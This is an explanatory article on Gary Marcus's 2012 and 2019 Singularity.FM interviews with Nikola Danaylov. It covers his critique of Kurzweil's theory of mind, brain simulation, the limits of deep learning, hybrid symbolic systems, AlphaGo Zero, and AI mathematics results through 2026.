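# Gary Marcus on Nikola Danaylov's Singularity.FM: The 2012 and 2019 Conversations on the Limits of Deep Learning

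## What are the two conversations, and how did Danaylov present Marcus?

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist, a popular science writer and one of the most persistent critics of how the AI industry builds its systems. Nikola Danaylov, who hosts a podcast about the technological singularity, published interviews with him in December 2012 and September 2019. The singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. Singularitarians expect that point to come and think it should shape how we live and plan, but Marcus came on the show both times as a doubter.

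People use the word more loosely than that definition suggests. Singularity Weblog, the site where Danaylov publishes the podcast, has an article with 17 definitions. In a famous early forecast, which Danaylov (2021) quotes in *Chapter 11*, the novelist Vernor Vinge predicted in 1993 that the technology for superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later brought the idea to a wide public with his book *The Singularity Is Near*, which argues that technologies improve at an accelerating rate, so anyone who extrapolates from the recent past will underestimate future progress.

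Marcus's disagreement is mostly about method. Both sides aim for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Deep learning, the dominant technique by 2019, trains neural networks of many layers on large amounts of data. A program adjusts the strengths of millions of connections until the network's outputs fit the examples. A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and it underlies today's chatbots and AI agents. Symbolic AI is an older tradition that uses explicit symbols, variables and rules, as algebra and ordinary computer programs do. A rule such as "if x is a parent of y, then y is a child of x" holds for every x and y, including people who do not appear in the system's data. A hybrid (or neurosymbolic) system combines neural networks with symbolic parts such as rules, search or a proof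 checker. Common sense, in this debate, is the everyday knowledge of objects, people, space, time and cause that people use without being told, for instance that an upturned cup will not hold coffee.

### The host and the guest

Danaylov grew up in Bulgaria, studied philosophy and then took a master's degree in international relations in Canada, with a thesis on drone warfare. In a 2026 interview, Philosophy Portal's *The Technological Singularity as Story*, he recalls graduating into the 2008 financial crisis, sending out more than 300 résumés and getting one job interview. So he started a website. He wrote as Socrates, a name fellow soldiers in the Bulgarian army had given him as an insult for asking too many questions. He then began interviewing people, first under the name Singularity 1 on 1 and later as Singularity.FM. Play Podcasts' *Singularity.FM* lists episodes from 2010 onward and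 had reached 332 by May 2026, though some of the later ones are Danaylov's own talks and book chapters.

Marcus was a professor of psychology at the time of the first interview, in 2012, and the author of *Guitar Zero*, on learning music, and *Kluge*, on the evolution of the mind. By the second, in 2019, he was professor emeritus at New York University. He had founded a machine learning company, Geometric Intelligence, which Uber bought in 2016. He was now running another, Robust.AI, and had written *Rebooting AI* with Ernest Davis, so he had a new company and a new book to promote.

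### What Danaylov's notes record

Danaylov posts notes with each episode: a short introduction, a list of topics and a biography of the guest. In the notes for the episode of 22 December 2012, *Gary Marcus on AI*, Danaylov (2012) explains that he invited Marcus because of his *New Yorker* article "Ray Kurzweil's Dubious New Theory of Mind". They discussed psychology, how Marcus came to it, and his view that evolution made the human mind a kluge, his word for a clumsy solution that works well enough. They also discussed why the best approach to AI lies "at the bridge between neuroscience and psychology", and several projects that started from the brain: Henry Markram's Blue Brain, which set out to simulate brain tissue in a computer; Randal Koene's work on whole brain emulation, the copying of a brain into software; and Dharmendra Modha's SyNAPSE, which designed chips modelled on neurons.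 Other topics were Kurzweil's theory and the lessons of Deep Blue and Watson, the IBM machines that won at chess and at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The last topics listed are the singularity and the ethics of creating "friendly" AI, meaning AI that would be safe for people.

The second interview, of 9 September 2019, ran for 90 minutes. Its topic list, in *Gary Marcus on Rebooting AI* (Danaylov, 2019), is nearly twice as long as the first interview's. It includes the company DeepMind's victory at the board game Go, "what it does and doesn't mean for AGI", and DeepMind's later work on a program that learned Go without records of human games. It also includes closed versus open systems, the limits of deep learning, and "the myth of the master algorithm", a single learning procedure that could extract all knowledge from data. On safety, Danaylov lists trust in AI, Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics,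 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paper clips. The rest of the conversation covered the Turing test, Kurzweil's timeline for the singularity, the difficulty of defining intelligence, consciousness in people and machines, three other thinkers' views on AGI, and Robust.AI's plans.

Both lists include Kurzweil, a machine that beat people at a game, and the question of how to make AI safe. The projects to copy or simulate the brain are only on the 2012 list, and deep learning is only on the 2019 list. Large language models are on neither. Marcus may well have mentioned deep learning in 2012, but Danaylov did not think it important enough to list, so it would be a mistake to treat that conversation as an early round of the argument over deep learning.

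Danaylov seems not to have interviewed Marcus a third time. His page of Marcus episodes and the Singularity Weblog index of posts, which runs to 10 July 2026, list only these two interviews. This is a pity, since chatbots reached the general public after the second.

These notes are good evidence of why Danaylov invited Marcus, what he wanted listeners to expect and which subjects came up, but poor evidence of what Marcus said. A phrase like "the limits of deep learning" identifies a subject and, at most, his general position, but not which limits he named, how firmly he spoke, or whether Danaylov pushed back. Danaylov often adds a favourite quotation from the guest, as he did for Kurzweil and for the linguist Noam Chomsky, but neither Marcus post has one, and neither has a transcript. Even the phrases that sound like Marcus's opinions, such as the one about the bridge between neuroscience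 and psychology, are in Danaylov's words. Danaylov also last edited the 2012 page in June 2024, so some of its wording may be later than the interview. Marcus's own writings from the same years are a safer source for his arguments.

### From Kurzweil's critic to the field's contrarian

Danaylov framed his 2012 introduction around Ray Kurzweil. In *My Interview With Ray Kurzweil, His New Book And Your Questions* (2012), he wrote that without *The Singularity Is Near* he would be neither blogging nor podcasting, and that Kurzweil had been the guest he most wanted since the first episode. The Kurzweil interview took three years to arrange and appeared on 13 October 2012. In the notes to it, Singularity Weblog's *Ray Kurzweil on How To Create A Mind* (2012), Danaylov admits to "great excitement and some trepidation". The topics included Kurzweil's forthcoming book, its theory of mind and the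 value of reverse-engineering the brain.

Ten weeks later, Danaylov interviewed Marcus, who had just called that theory dubious in a national magazine. The stated purpose was to let Marcus "talk more about his argument", and the introduction stresses that he is "not only a professor in psychology but also a computer scientist, programmer ...". Danaylov neither defends Kurzweil there nor sides with Marcus. A few months later, on Singularity Weblog, he described his second interview with the economist Robin Hanson as the most vigorous debate in the show's history, but he said nothing like that about Marcus. Although Danaylov owed much to Kurzweil, he treated Marcus fairly, at least in writing.

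By 2019 Kurzweil was only half of one item in a list of thirteen. Danaylov now wanted Marcus's "contrarian views" on what had happened in AI and what had not. He called Marcus "a skeptic on the current approaches and progress" toward AGI, but "an optimist that we will eventually figure it all out", and added that he had learned a lot from him. People often miss this distinction in Marcus between doubting a method and doubting the goal. The description also suits the audience, because someone who hopes for the singularity can listen much more comfortably to a guest who thinks engineers are using the wrong method than to one who thinks the goal is impossible.

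Still, "contrarian" is an odd word for Marcus compared with the show's other guests, though many of them were believers in the singularity. Besides Kurzweil, they included Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, who predicted superhuman AI this century, and the physicist Frank Tipler, who held that the laws of physics made the singularity inevitable. Max More belongs with them more loosely. He is a prominent transhumanist, meaning he wants technology to carry people past their biological limits, but his featured episode has little to do with AI forecasts. It is a tour of Alcor, a company that preserves the dead at low temperature in the hope of reviving them.

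Danaylov had interviewed doubters before Marcus, though. Earlier in 2012 he had talked to Michael Shermer, a professional sceptic; the science fiction writer Karl Schroeder, under the title "The Singularity is an Old Idea"; and the novelist Cory Doctorow, who called the singularity a "progressive apocalypse". Later guests included the neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis and the mathematician Ronald Cicurel ("The Singularity Isn't Near and the Brain Can't Be Simulated"), and, in 2020, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who found Kurzweil's books "mostly ridiculous". The sceptic Danaylov features is Chomsky, whose interview is one of eight featured episodes in the episode list of Singularity.FM's *Singularity Podcast*, along with Kurzweil's and More's. The list does not feature either of the Marcus interviews.

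Chomsky and Marcus hold different positions on AGI, although the title of Chomsky's episode, "The Singularity is Science Fiction!", sounds like a stronger version of Marcus's view. In the half-hour conversation that Danaylov (2013) describes in *Noam Chomsky on AI*, Chomsky dismissed Deep Blue and Watson as little more than publicity. He argued that a program is a theory written in a peculiar notation, that the test of any theory is whether it gives insight, and that these programs gave none. Of a theory of being smart, he said, "We're eons away from doing that." On that view, better engineering would not bring AGI much closer, because the science it needs is missing. Marcus, as Danaylov presents him, expects people to get there. The 2019 conversation seems to have taken up this contrast, since one of its topics was the views on AGI of Chomsky, Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, and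 David Ferrucci, who led the Watson team. All three had been guests on the show. Marcus was contrarian toward the AI industry of 2019, which was investing mostly in deep learning, but many other guests on Danaylov's podcast were contrarian too.

### Danaylov's own change of mind

Danaylov's views had also changed. In *A Transhumanist Manifesto* (2010), he declared that intelligence "wants to be free" and that biology keeps it in chains. By June 2015, after five years and 170 experts, he was less convinced that the singularity would happen, according to another podcast's hosts, whose summary he reposted in *Nikola Danaylov on Review the Future Podcast* (2015). He had found no consensus among his guests, only clusters of opinion, a few of which matched academic disciplines. In *Transhumanist Manifestos and Dilemmas* (2024), he described the manifesto as the work of someone who had mistaken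 a hard question for an easy one, and he said he was "back to doubt".

Danaylov does not mention Marcus in his account of how this happened. He told Philosophy Portal that for four or five years he was "a total singularity fan" who could see the world through only one model, and he credits Schroeder with ending that. Schroeder advised him to treat the singularity as a camera lens, useful but to be swapped for another now and then. If Danaylov means his first interview with Schroeder, as he seems to, the advice came some months before Marcus's first appearance. The invitation to Marcus would then be an early result of Danaylov's new open-mindedness rather than a cause of it. But Danaylov may remember the change as neater than it was, since in October 2012 he was still writing about Kurzweil as a disciple would.

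Danaylov eventually came to see the singularity as a story rather than a prophecy. In *The Singularity Is a Story, Not a Prison* (2026), he holds that the future is "up for grabs", and that people who call a technological outcome inevitable are talking everyone else out of a choice. His view had changed a lot since 2010, but he had not come to doubt AI. In 2021 he wrote that most experts expect machines to match human intelligence in time, and that there is no reason why they should stop there. He objected to the idea of a single destiny: "a multiplicity is ethically better than a singularity." In December 2025, in a post that Play Podcasts reproduces, he found one entrepreneur's announcement of AGI "credible".

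Danaylov has not said whether his change of mind shaped the 2019 introduction, so any answer is inference. The timing fits. In 2012, when he was still close to Kurzweil, he introduced Marcus as Kurzweil's critic. In 2019, four years after admitting to doubts, he introduced Marcus as someone with a position of his own, and one rather like Danaylov's, sceptical about the advertised route and open about where it leads. But Marcus also had a new book out, about the state of AI rather than Kurzweil, and introductions to authors on book tours tend to follow the book. "Skeptic" and "optimist" may simply describe Marcus's views accurately. The choice of guest doesn't prove anything either, since Danaylov was already inviting sceptics in 2012. His change of mind probably made him a more sympathetic host the second time, but the book is enough to explain most of the wording.

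## What did Marcus argue against Kurzweil's theory of mind in 2012?

Marcus argued that Kurzweil had described familiar software and presented it as a discovery about the brain. Kurzweil's book, *How to Create a Mind: The Secret of Human Thought Revealed*, came out on 13 November 2012. Marcus's review, "Ray Kurzweil's Dubious New Theory of Mind", appeared on the *New Yorker*'s website two days later.

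### One module, 300 million times

Kurzweil's theory is about the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which evolved with the mammals and which people use for perception, planning and language. "It all runs the same algorithm," he told O'Keefe (2013) in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, an interview for *Fortune*. Much of neuroscience assumes instead that different regions of the brain run different procedures for different jobs. Kurzweil says the neocortex repeats a module of about 100 neurons some 300 million times, and that each module learns a pattern and sends a signal when that pattern turns up.

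Reading is an example of how this is supposed to work. The lowest modules respond to single strokes, such as a diagonal, a horizontal bar or a curve. They send signals up to modules for letters, and the module for A fires when two diagonals and a crossbar arrive together. Letter modules feed word modules, so T, R, A, I and N in the right order set off the module for "train". Signals also travel downwards. If a coffee stain hides most of the I, the word module still has the other four letters, and its downward signal makes the I module easier to set off, so a faint vertical stroke is enough.

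Kurzweil thinks that more levels of the same kind account for nearly all thought, including memory. He points out that people who can easily recite the alphabet have trouble reciting it backwards, which suggests to him that the brain stores patterns as ordered sequences. In his theory, a newborn's modules hold very little, and the hierarchy fills up through experience.

The theory would appeal to an engineer because it requires understanding only one of the 300 million modules and the rule for connecting it to the rest. Kurzweil proposed to build the hierarchy out of hidden Markov models, which are statistical models that infer a hidden sequence (the words someone spoke) from a noisy visible one (the sound). He would tune them with genetic algorithms, which try many random variations and keep the best. After that, much of the gain in ability should come from adding more modules. He told O'Keefe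 that growing more neocortex had made language, art and science possible for our ancestors, and he expected people to add further modules through the cloud.

### Marcus's review

Marcus liked parts of the book, including its discussions of the computing pioneers Alan Turing and John von Neumann. His main objection was that Kurzweil had promised to reverse-engineer the brain but had instead built a theory of the mind from his own software. The blog post *Early take on Kurzweil's 'How to Create a Mind'* (2012) quotes Marcus as writing that Kurzweil had managed only to "reverse engineer his own companies' computer systems." Marcus added that Kurzweil knew AI better than neuroscience, neuroscience better than psychology, and the AI of thirty years earlier better than the AI of 2012.

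Kurzweil's theory does resemble his earlier work. In the 1980s and 1990s he led a team that used hierarchical hidden Markov models to recognise speech, and he now proposed to build a mind out of the same models. In *Delusions of a "besotted technophile"* (2013), Prospect's reviewer also noticed the resemblance, and called it "a happy coincidence" that the neocortex should turn out to work just like Kurzweil's voice recognition software.

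But where an idea came from does not settle whether it is true. Speech has a hierarchy of sounds, words and phrases, and a brain and a program that both process it might well arrive at similar solutions. Still, if Kurzweil modelled his theory of the brain on his software, their similarity is not evidence for the theory, and he needs evidence from the brain itself. He did offer some, citing findings that connections in the neocortex form a regular grid, but such a grid could carry many different computations.

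Marcus also thought the theory was old. He compared it to the neocognitron, a 1980 computer model of vision, and even more closely to inventor Jeff Hawkins's hierarchical temporal memory. In the book, Kurzweil acknowledges the similarity to Hawkins's work but argues that his own version detects patterns better. Marcus replied, in effect, that such a theory needs a working computer model to prove it, and that programmers had already built many similar systems, often with poor results.

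This last objection has aged badly. The neocognitron is an ancestor of the image-recognition networks that made deep learning famous in the same autumn of 2012, and deep learning relies on layers of learned pattern detectors. Kurzweil can't take much credit for that, since in his book he showed little enthusiasm for neural networks and favored hidden Markov models and genetic algorithms, which have since fallen largely out of use. Still, his general recipe of many similar units, several layers and a great deal of experience worked much better as engineering than Marcus's remark suggested.

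Kurzweil does not mention Marcus in the *Fortune* interview, but his admirers defended the approach on other grounds. Stolyarov, in *Review of Ray Kurzweil's "How to Create a Mind"*, finds it persuasive because a hierarchy of simple pattern-recognising procedures can produce sophisticated behaviour, so engineers need not copy every detail of the brain. This is a fair defence of the book's plan for building AI, but a weaker defence of its claim about how the neocortex works.

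### Why a kluge would not have one mechanism

Marcus had a general reason to distrust any theory that puts a single mechanism behind the whole mind. In his book *Kluge* he argued that evolution cannot start afresh. It can only modify what an animal already has, and a small improvement will spread even where a new design would be far better. The human spine, for example, is a poor way to support an animal that walks on two legs. Marcus thought the mind evolved the same way. If so, it is more likely to contain many mechanisms of different ages and quality, joined awkwardly, than 300 million copies of one elegant device.

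That expectation isn't proof, though. Evolution copies structures easily, and the neocortex is a fairly recent addition to the brain, so an untidy process could well have produced one good module and repeated it.

Two years after the review, Marcus gave a fuller argument with the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone and the Google researcher Tom Dean. *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation* (Marcus, Marblestone and Dean, 2014) cites Kurzweil's book as one statement of the view that the neocortex repeats a single computation. After forty years, they write, supporters of this view still don't agree on what that computation is. They propose that the cortex contains many different building blocks, like the basic instructions of a microprocessor, with some for recognising patterns and others for holding things in memory, putting actions in order, or directing information from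 one area to another. They accept that evolution makes copies, but the copies drift apart and take on new jobs, as duplicated genes do. Their disagreement with Kurzweil is therefore about how much the copies have changed.

The anatomy suggests that they have changed quite a lot. Pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, receive signals through small outgrowths called spines. Marcus and colleagues report that these cells have up to 23 times as many spines in the prefrontal cortex as in the primary visual areas. The mix of inhibitory cells also differs between those regions. In the motor cortex, local connections run mostly from the upper layers down, while in the primary sensory areas the upward connections are prominent.

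Believers in a uniform cortex can point to a famous experiment in which the neuroscientist Mriganka Sur and collaborators rerouted visual input to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound, and that part learned to process what the animal saw. Marcus and colleagues answered that the resulting vision was defective, that the auditory cortex kept some of its own properties, and that researchers had shown this kind of adaptation only in primary sensory areas, which might all be pattern recognisers anyway. They knew of no one who had shown it in the prefrontal cortex.

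None of this refutes Kurzweil, because two regions can differ in their wiring and still run one algorithm with different settings. Marcus and colleagues admit that they have no clear account of what the building blocks do, and they describe their own table of candidates as a preliminary guess. On the evidence of 2014, a varied cortex looks more likely than a uniform one, but neither side could identify the computations, so neither theory is much use to someone who wants to build a machine.

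### Watson, and the bridge to psychology

Marcus also drew on machines to argue for variety. His November 2012 *New Yorker* article, *Is "Deep Learning" a Revolution in Artificial Intelligence?* (Marcus, 2012), described Watson as a "very complicated ensemble of techniques", with methods like deep learning just one element alongside statistical inference and logical deduction. On this description, Watson was something of a kluge itself. It shows that a mixture can work, but one example can't show that a mixture is necessary. Kurzweil also admired Watson, and thought it did so well because it combined hand-written knowledge with learning. He and Marcus disagreed more about the brain than about how to win at *Jeopardy!*. Danaylov lists Deep Blue beside Watson in his 2012 notes but doesn't record which lesson Marcus took from it.

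The notes also don't explain the bridge between neuroscience and psychology that Marcus favoured, but the 2014 paper shows what it could be. Psychologists and cognitive modellers work from the top down to identify what a mind must be able to compute, while neuroscientists work from the bottom up to find out what circuits can do. Marcus and colleagues wanted a catalogue that would match those computations with the circuits that could perform them.

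Their main example is variable binding, the linking of a role to whatever fills it. To understand "the dog chased the cat", a person must attach *dog* to the role of subject and *cat* to the role of object, and be able to swap them. Psychology shows that any theory of language must explain this ability, but how neurons produce it is a separate question, and the paper sets out several possible answers. One group of cells might hold a pointer to another, as a computer's memory address does. Two groups might fire in rhythm to mark that they belong together. Or the brain might combine the activity patterns for *dog* and *subject*, by something like multiplication, into a new pattern that stands for the pair. Marcus and colleagues asked for experiments that could tell these mechanisms apart. Behavioural studies alone could not do so, though without them researchers who study cells might never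 think to look for such mechanisms.

Marcus kept to the same idea after he had founded a company. Computers could find any sentence on the web but could not summarise an article in a way people would trust, so researchers "should be studying human beings to understand how they do it better", said Marcus, in *Is Big Data Taking Us Closer to the Deeper Questions in Artificial Intelligence?*

### Did Marcus bet on simulating the brain?

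Danaylov revisited the first interview in a 2026 post, which the Lifeboat Foundation republished. He credits Marcus with saying in 2012 that intelligence is not just pattern matching and that "scale alone" would not produce real AI. The one mistake he points to is that Marcus "bet big on neuroscience", including attempts to simulate or copy the brain such as Blue Brain and whole brain emulation, but the breakthroughs then came from a different direction.

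Marcus deserves the credit on pattern matching, since he had just attacked a theory that used it to explain almost everything. Whether he deserves it on scale is less clear. The 2012 notes don't list scale as a topic, and when Marcus and colleagues discussed size in 2014, they meant the size of brains. They doubted that the human cortex is simply a larger version of other mammals' and suggested that some new kind of computation had evolved in it. That contradicts Kurzweil's claim about extra neocortex, and it is related to the later argument about ever larger neural networks but not the same.

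The alleged bet confuses emulating a brain with understanding how it works, which is the aim of the bridge Marcus proposed. An emulation only has to copy the brain in enough detail to behave like the original, whether or not anybody understands why. In his 2012 notes, Danaylov describes the bridge as the best approach and then lists Blue Brain, whole brain emulation and SyNAPSE as "other projects", which reads more like a comparison than an endorsement. Marcus may have been kinder to those projects in conversation than the notes suggest. The kluge view could even be a reason to favour them, because if the mind has no neat principles, copying all of it may be the only way to reproduce it. But in 2014 he and his co-authors asked for a catalogue of computations rather than a bigger simulation.

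People who bet on brain simulation in 2012 are still waiting for a full simulated brain, which Blue Brain's planners had hoped to have by 2023. The strongest evidence of the difficulty comes from the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. Biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986, after about 15 years of work, but nobody can reliably work out what a nervous system does from its wiring alone, according to Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. They describe an experiment in which researchers stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured the responses across 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took routes that the diagram would not predict, because neurons also influence each other with chemicals released outside the synapses. OpenWorm, a project started in 2011 to simulate the whole animal, has a virtual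 worm that crawls but does not learn or follow smells. Zanichelli and colleagues note that the largest human sample mapped at this resolution is about a cubic millimetre, and researchers have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

Simulations of flies have been more successful. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that a simulation of the fly brain can reproduce some simple behaviour even if it gives every neuron the same properties and bases the strength of each connection on the number of synapses. He adds that wiring determines much more in a fly than in the mammalian cortex, which depends heavily on learning. In November 2026 researchers presented a virtual fly with neurons connected to each of its 96 leg muscles. When they prompted it to turn, activity in one group of neurons resembled recordings from live flies, 许 (2026) reports in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*.

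A good simulation, however, has to match the animal's neurons as well as its behaviour. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and three co-authors (2026) connected a worm's wiring diagram to the simulated body of a fly and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The fly walked very realistically, even though worms have no legs and the wiring had nothing to do with walking. With enough training of the network, almost any brain would probably have worked. Researchers need the kind of theory that Marcus was asking for to make a simulation match the neurons too.

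Danaylov is right about where the breakthroughs came from, but he is probably wrong about what Marcus bet on. A milder version of his criticism does hold. Engineers built large language models without waiting for a catalogue of the brain's computations, and their networks stack the same kind of block many times, which is closer to Kurzweil's picture than to Marcus's. Marcus and colleagues came close to the decisive idea, attention, which lets a network pick out the stored information that matters at each step and later became the core of the language models. The work they thought promising in 2014 included early networks that used attention, but they concluded that none of this work went far enough, partly because so much of it still relied on a single method.

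## Why did Marcus think deep learning needed symbols, and has that held up?

Marcus thought that neural networks were good at learning patterns but bad at learning rules, and that general intelligence needs both. He has been right that symbolic tools make AI more reliable, but he greatly underestimated how far networks could get without symbols built into them. In his 2019 notes, Danaylov pairs the limits of deep learning with the myth of the master algorithm. The two are related because deep learning cannot be the master algorithm if it has limits that more data cannot remove.

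### The ten concerns

In his November 2012 *New Yorker* article, Marcus called deep learning only part of what an intelligent machine would need. He wrote that it had no way to represent causes, such as the link between a disease and its symptoms, would probably struggle with abstract ideas like "sibling" or "identical to", and had no obvious means of drawing logical inferences. Marcus (2018) quoted this list in *Deep Learning*, judged that much of it still held, and expanded it to ten concerns.

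Some of the ten are about learning. Deep learning needs a great deal of data, copes badly with changed situations, and works best where the world stays the same. If someone tells you that a "schmister" is a sister over 10 and under 21, you know at once whether you have one, but the networks of 2018 could not learn from a definition. A DeepMind system played Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock down a wall, very well, and its admirers thought it had discovered how to tunnel through the wall. When researchers at the company Vicarious moved the paddle slightly up or down, a more advanced version of the system failed. Marcus concluded that the system had never had a concept of a wall or a paddle.

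Marcus had other concerns about what a network can represent. He thought deep learning had trouble with the nested structure of sentences, with inferences that go beyond what a text states, with telling causes from correlations, and with using knowledge people already have, such as Newton's laws. A network can easily learn that taller children know more words, but not that growing up explains both. He also listed questions that anyone can answer without training, such as whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or the pin. As far as he knew, nobody had tried deep learning on them.

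The remaining concerns, which matter most to engineers, are that networks are opaque, easy to fool and hard to build into larger systems. When the computer scientists Robin Jia and Percy Liang added distracting sentences to the passages in a reading test, the average accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%.

This was mostly fair as a description of 2018, and Marcus put "thus far" in nearly every heading, but much of it is now out of date. A current language model can use a new word after reading its definition, and it can answer questions about pins and carrots, although nobody gave it rules for either. The engineering concerns have held up better. Marcus thought many of the problems came from a single weakness, which was that networks do well on cases between the examples they were trained on and badly on cases outside them.

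### Copying numbers

His favourite demonstration dates from 1997, when he trained small networks to copy numbers. He wrote the numbers in binary, with one input unit and one output unit for each digit, and trained the networks on even numbers only, which always end in 0. Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, gives typical results:

| Input | Correct copy | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1110 | 1110 | 1110 |
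| 0011 | 0011 | 0010 |
| 1111 | 1111 | 1110 |

The network copied even numbers, including some it had never seen, but it turned 15 into 14. Adding units and layers made no difference.

The reason is how such networks learn. After each example, training changes each connection's strength in proportion to the error at its far end multiplied by the signal at its near end. The last input digit is 0 in every example, so this product is always 0 for the connections leading out of it, and they never change. The last output unit learns to give 0 whatever the other digits are. Learning to copy the first three digits doesn't help the network copy the fourth, because each digit has its own connections.

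A rule with a variable, f(x) = x, avoids the problem. The program binds x to the input and returns it. A programmer defines that operation once for every possible input, so it works on 1111 without any training. Marcus thinks people have something similar from early in life. In an experiment he ran with colleagues, seven-month-old babies heard syllables in patterns like *la ta ta* for two minutes and then recognised the same pattern in new syllables.

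The copying example proves less than it seems to, though, because the even numbers fit two rules equally well: "copy every digit" and "copy all but the last digit, then write 0". The network's answers are consistent with all its training examples. People prefer the first rule because they assume that all the digits work alike, and an engineer can build the same assumption into a network by making every digit share one set of connection strengths. Marcus accepts that the result depends on how one sets up the problem, and that convolution, which shares connections across the positions in an image, solves one class of such problems, but he says there is no general solution. Today's language models also share their connection strengths across positions, and attention lets them copy a word from one place to another, so they shouldn't be expected to repeat the 1997 failure.

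### The master algorithm and the game of Go

The computer scientist Pedro Domingos made the phrase "master algorithm" popular with a 2015 book of that name. Marcus's clearest answer to the idea is a formula. Cognition, writes Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, is a function of four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for built-in algorithms, r for built-in ways of representing things, k for built-in knowledge and e for experience. A true blank slate would have no r or k and almost no a, and learn everything else from experience. Marcus replied that a can never be zero. According to the No Free Lunch theorem, no learning algorithm is best for every problem, so each one must start with assumptions that suit some problems better than others.

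The theorem is weaker support than it sounds, because it covers all conceivable problems, and most of those are noise that no one would want to learn. One algorithm could still be very good at nearly every problem people care about. Researchers therefore have to find out by experiment how much a designer must build in, as Marcus himself says. In a 2017 debate he proposed ten candidates, including causality, operations over variables and representations of objects. His opponent, the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, said none of them had to be innate.

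Two weeks after that debate, DeepMind published what looked like the best experiment so far. Its paper, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described AlphaGo Zero, a program that began with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. For any position, its neural network gave each move a probability and estimated who would win. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search used those guesses to explore promising sequences of moves and replies, and usually found a better move than the network alone. The program then trained the network to predict the moves that the search had preferred and the winner of the finished game. As the network improved, so did the search, which gave the network better games to learn from. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After forty days, a larger version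 won 89 of 100 games against the strongest earlier program.

DeepMind wrote that AlphaGo Zero had started *tabula rasa*, as a blank slate. Marcus admired the result but rejected that description, because DeepMind's programmers had supplied the tree search, the rules, the layout of the board and a way to exploit its symmetry (a Go position is equivalent when rotated or reflected). They left the symmetry out when they adapted the program to chess, and that choice also took human knowledge. DeepMind's earlier Atari system had much less built in, and Marcus suspected that it would have failed at Go. He called AlphaGo Zero and its relatives hybrids, much closer to what he had been recommending than to pure deep learning.

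Marcus was right that the program was not a blank slate. But DeepMind had said openly that it knew the rules, and it did lack what most people would think of as human knowledge, the strategy that players have built up over thousands of years. He was less accurate in expecting that a system for both Atari and board games would need more built-in machinery than either system had alone. In 2019 DeepMind's MuZero played both. It kept the tree search but learned to predict the effects of its moves instead of relying on the rules to plan ahead.

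### Closed and open systems

Marcus's main reason for not reading too much into Go is that it is a closed system rather than an open one. The rules never change, both players can see the whole board, and every game has a clear result. A program can play itself millions of times and score each game by which side won.

Much of life is open-ended. When the air filters failed on Apollo 13, the engineers had to improvise a replacement from what was on the spacecraft, with no earlier examples to practise on. Conditions can also change after training. Google Flu Trends predicted flu outbreaks well from people's web searches for a while, but missed the peak of the 2013 season. Marcus thought DeepMind might have to retrain its Go program from scratch even for a different board size.

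Marcus thinks success on a narrow class of problems shows only that the same methods may work on similar ones, and that we should be less confident the more the problems differ. That is good advice about evidence, but it doesn't show that the methods will fail elsewhere.

### Hybrids or computing power?

Marcus never wanted to abandon deep learning. He compared it to a power screwdriver, a fine tool for someone who also has hammers and pliers. According to the headline summary of his 2018 Nautilus essay, *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols*, AI will need "both deep learning and symbol manipulation". Networks would handle perception and learn from large amounts of data, and symbolic parts would handle abstraction and inference. Symbols alone wouldn't be enough because, although a rule with a variable works perfectly, it doesn't explain how a machine could learn it.

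By 2020 Marcus thought that, besides a mixture of techniques, a robust system would need a large store of abstract knowledge, much of it about causes, along with ways of reasoning and internal models of the situation it was dealing with. Without detailed internal models, he wrote, AI systems "will forever resemble GPT-2", a language model from 2019. When told that six frogs were on a log, two left and three joined, GPT-2 answered that there were seventeen frogs.

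Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward), had drawn the opposite lesson from the same history. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", which Marcus quotes, he says that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers like to build their knowledge of a subject into their systems, he argues, but in the long run this complicates the systems, and methods that simply use more computing power overtake them. Marcus replied that Sutton's examples, such as games and speech recognition, all come from closed domains.

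Go can't settle the argument between Marcus and Sutton, because each can cite it as evidence for his view. Marcus counts tree search as symbolic, while Sutton counts search, like learning, as a general method that improves with more computing power. Their actual disagreement is about whether people have to design structure and knowledge into a system or whether training can produce them.

Ordinary language is a better test because Marcus himself called it open-ended, and Sutton's view has held up better there. GPT-2's successors kept its basic design but, with far more data, computing power and training, became able to count frogs without anyone writing a theory of frogs and logs. Mathematics seemed to support Marcus more when, in 2024, Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad using several programs, including one that searched for proofs in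 Lean, a symbolic proof checker. But in 2025 it reached gold-medal standard with a language model that wrote its proofs in ordinary language.

### The proofs of 2026

Olympiad problems have known answers. In October 2025 some OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved open problems, then faced a backlash when it emerged that the model had found existing solutions in the literature. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, OpenAI described it as a general-purpose reasoning model, not trained specifically for mathematics or designed to search for proofs. The key ideas in the disproof came from algebraic number theory, which OpenAI calls a very different part of mathematics. This is hard to reconcile with the concern that deep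 learning transfers poorly.

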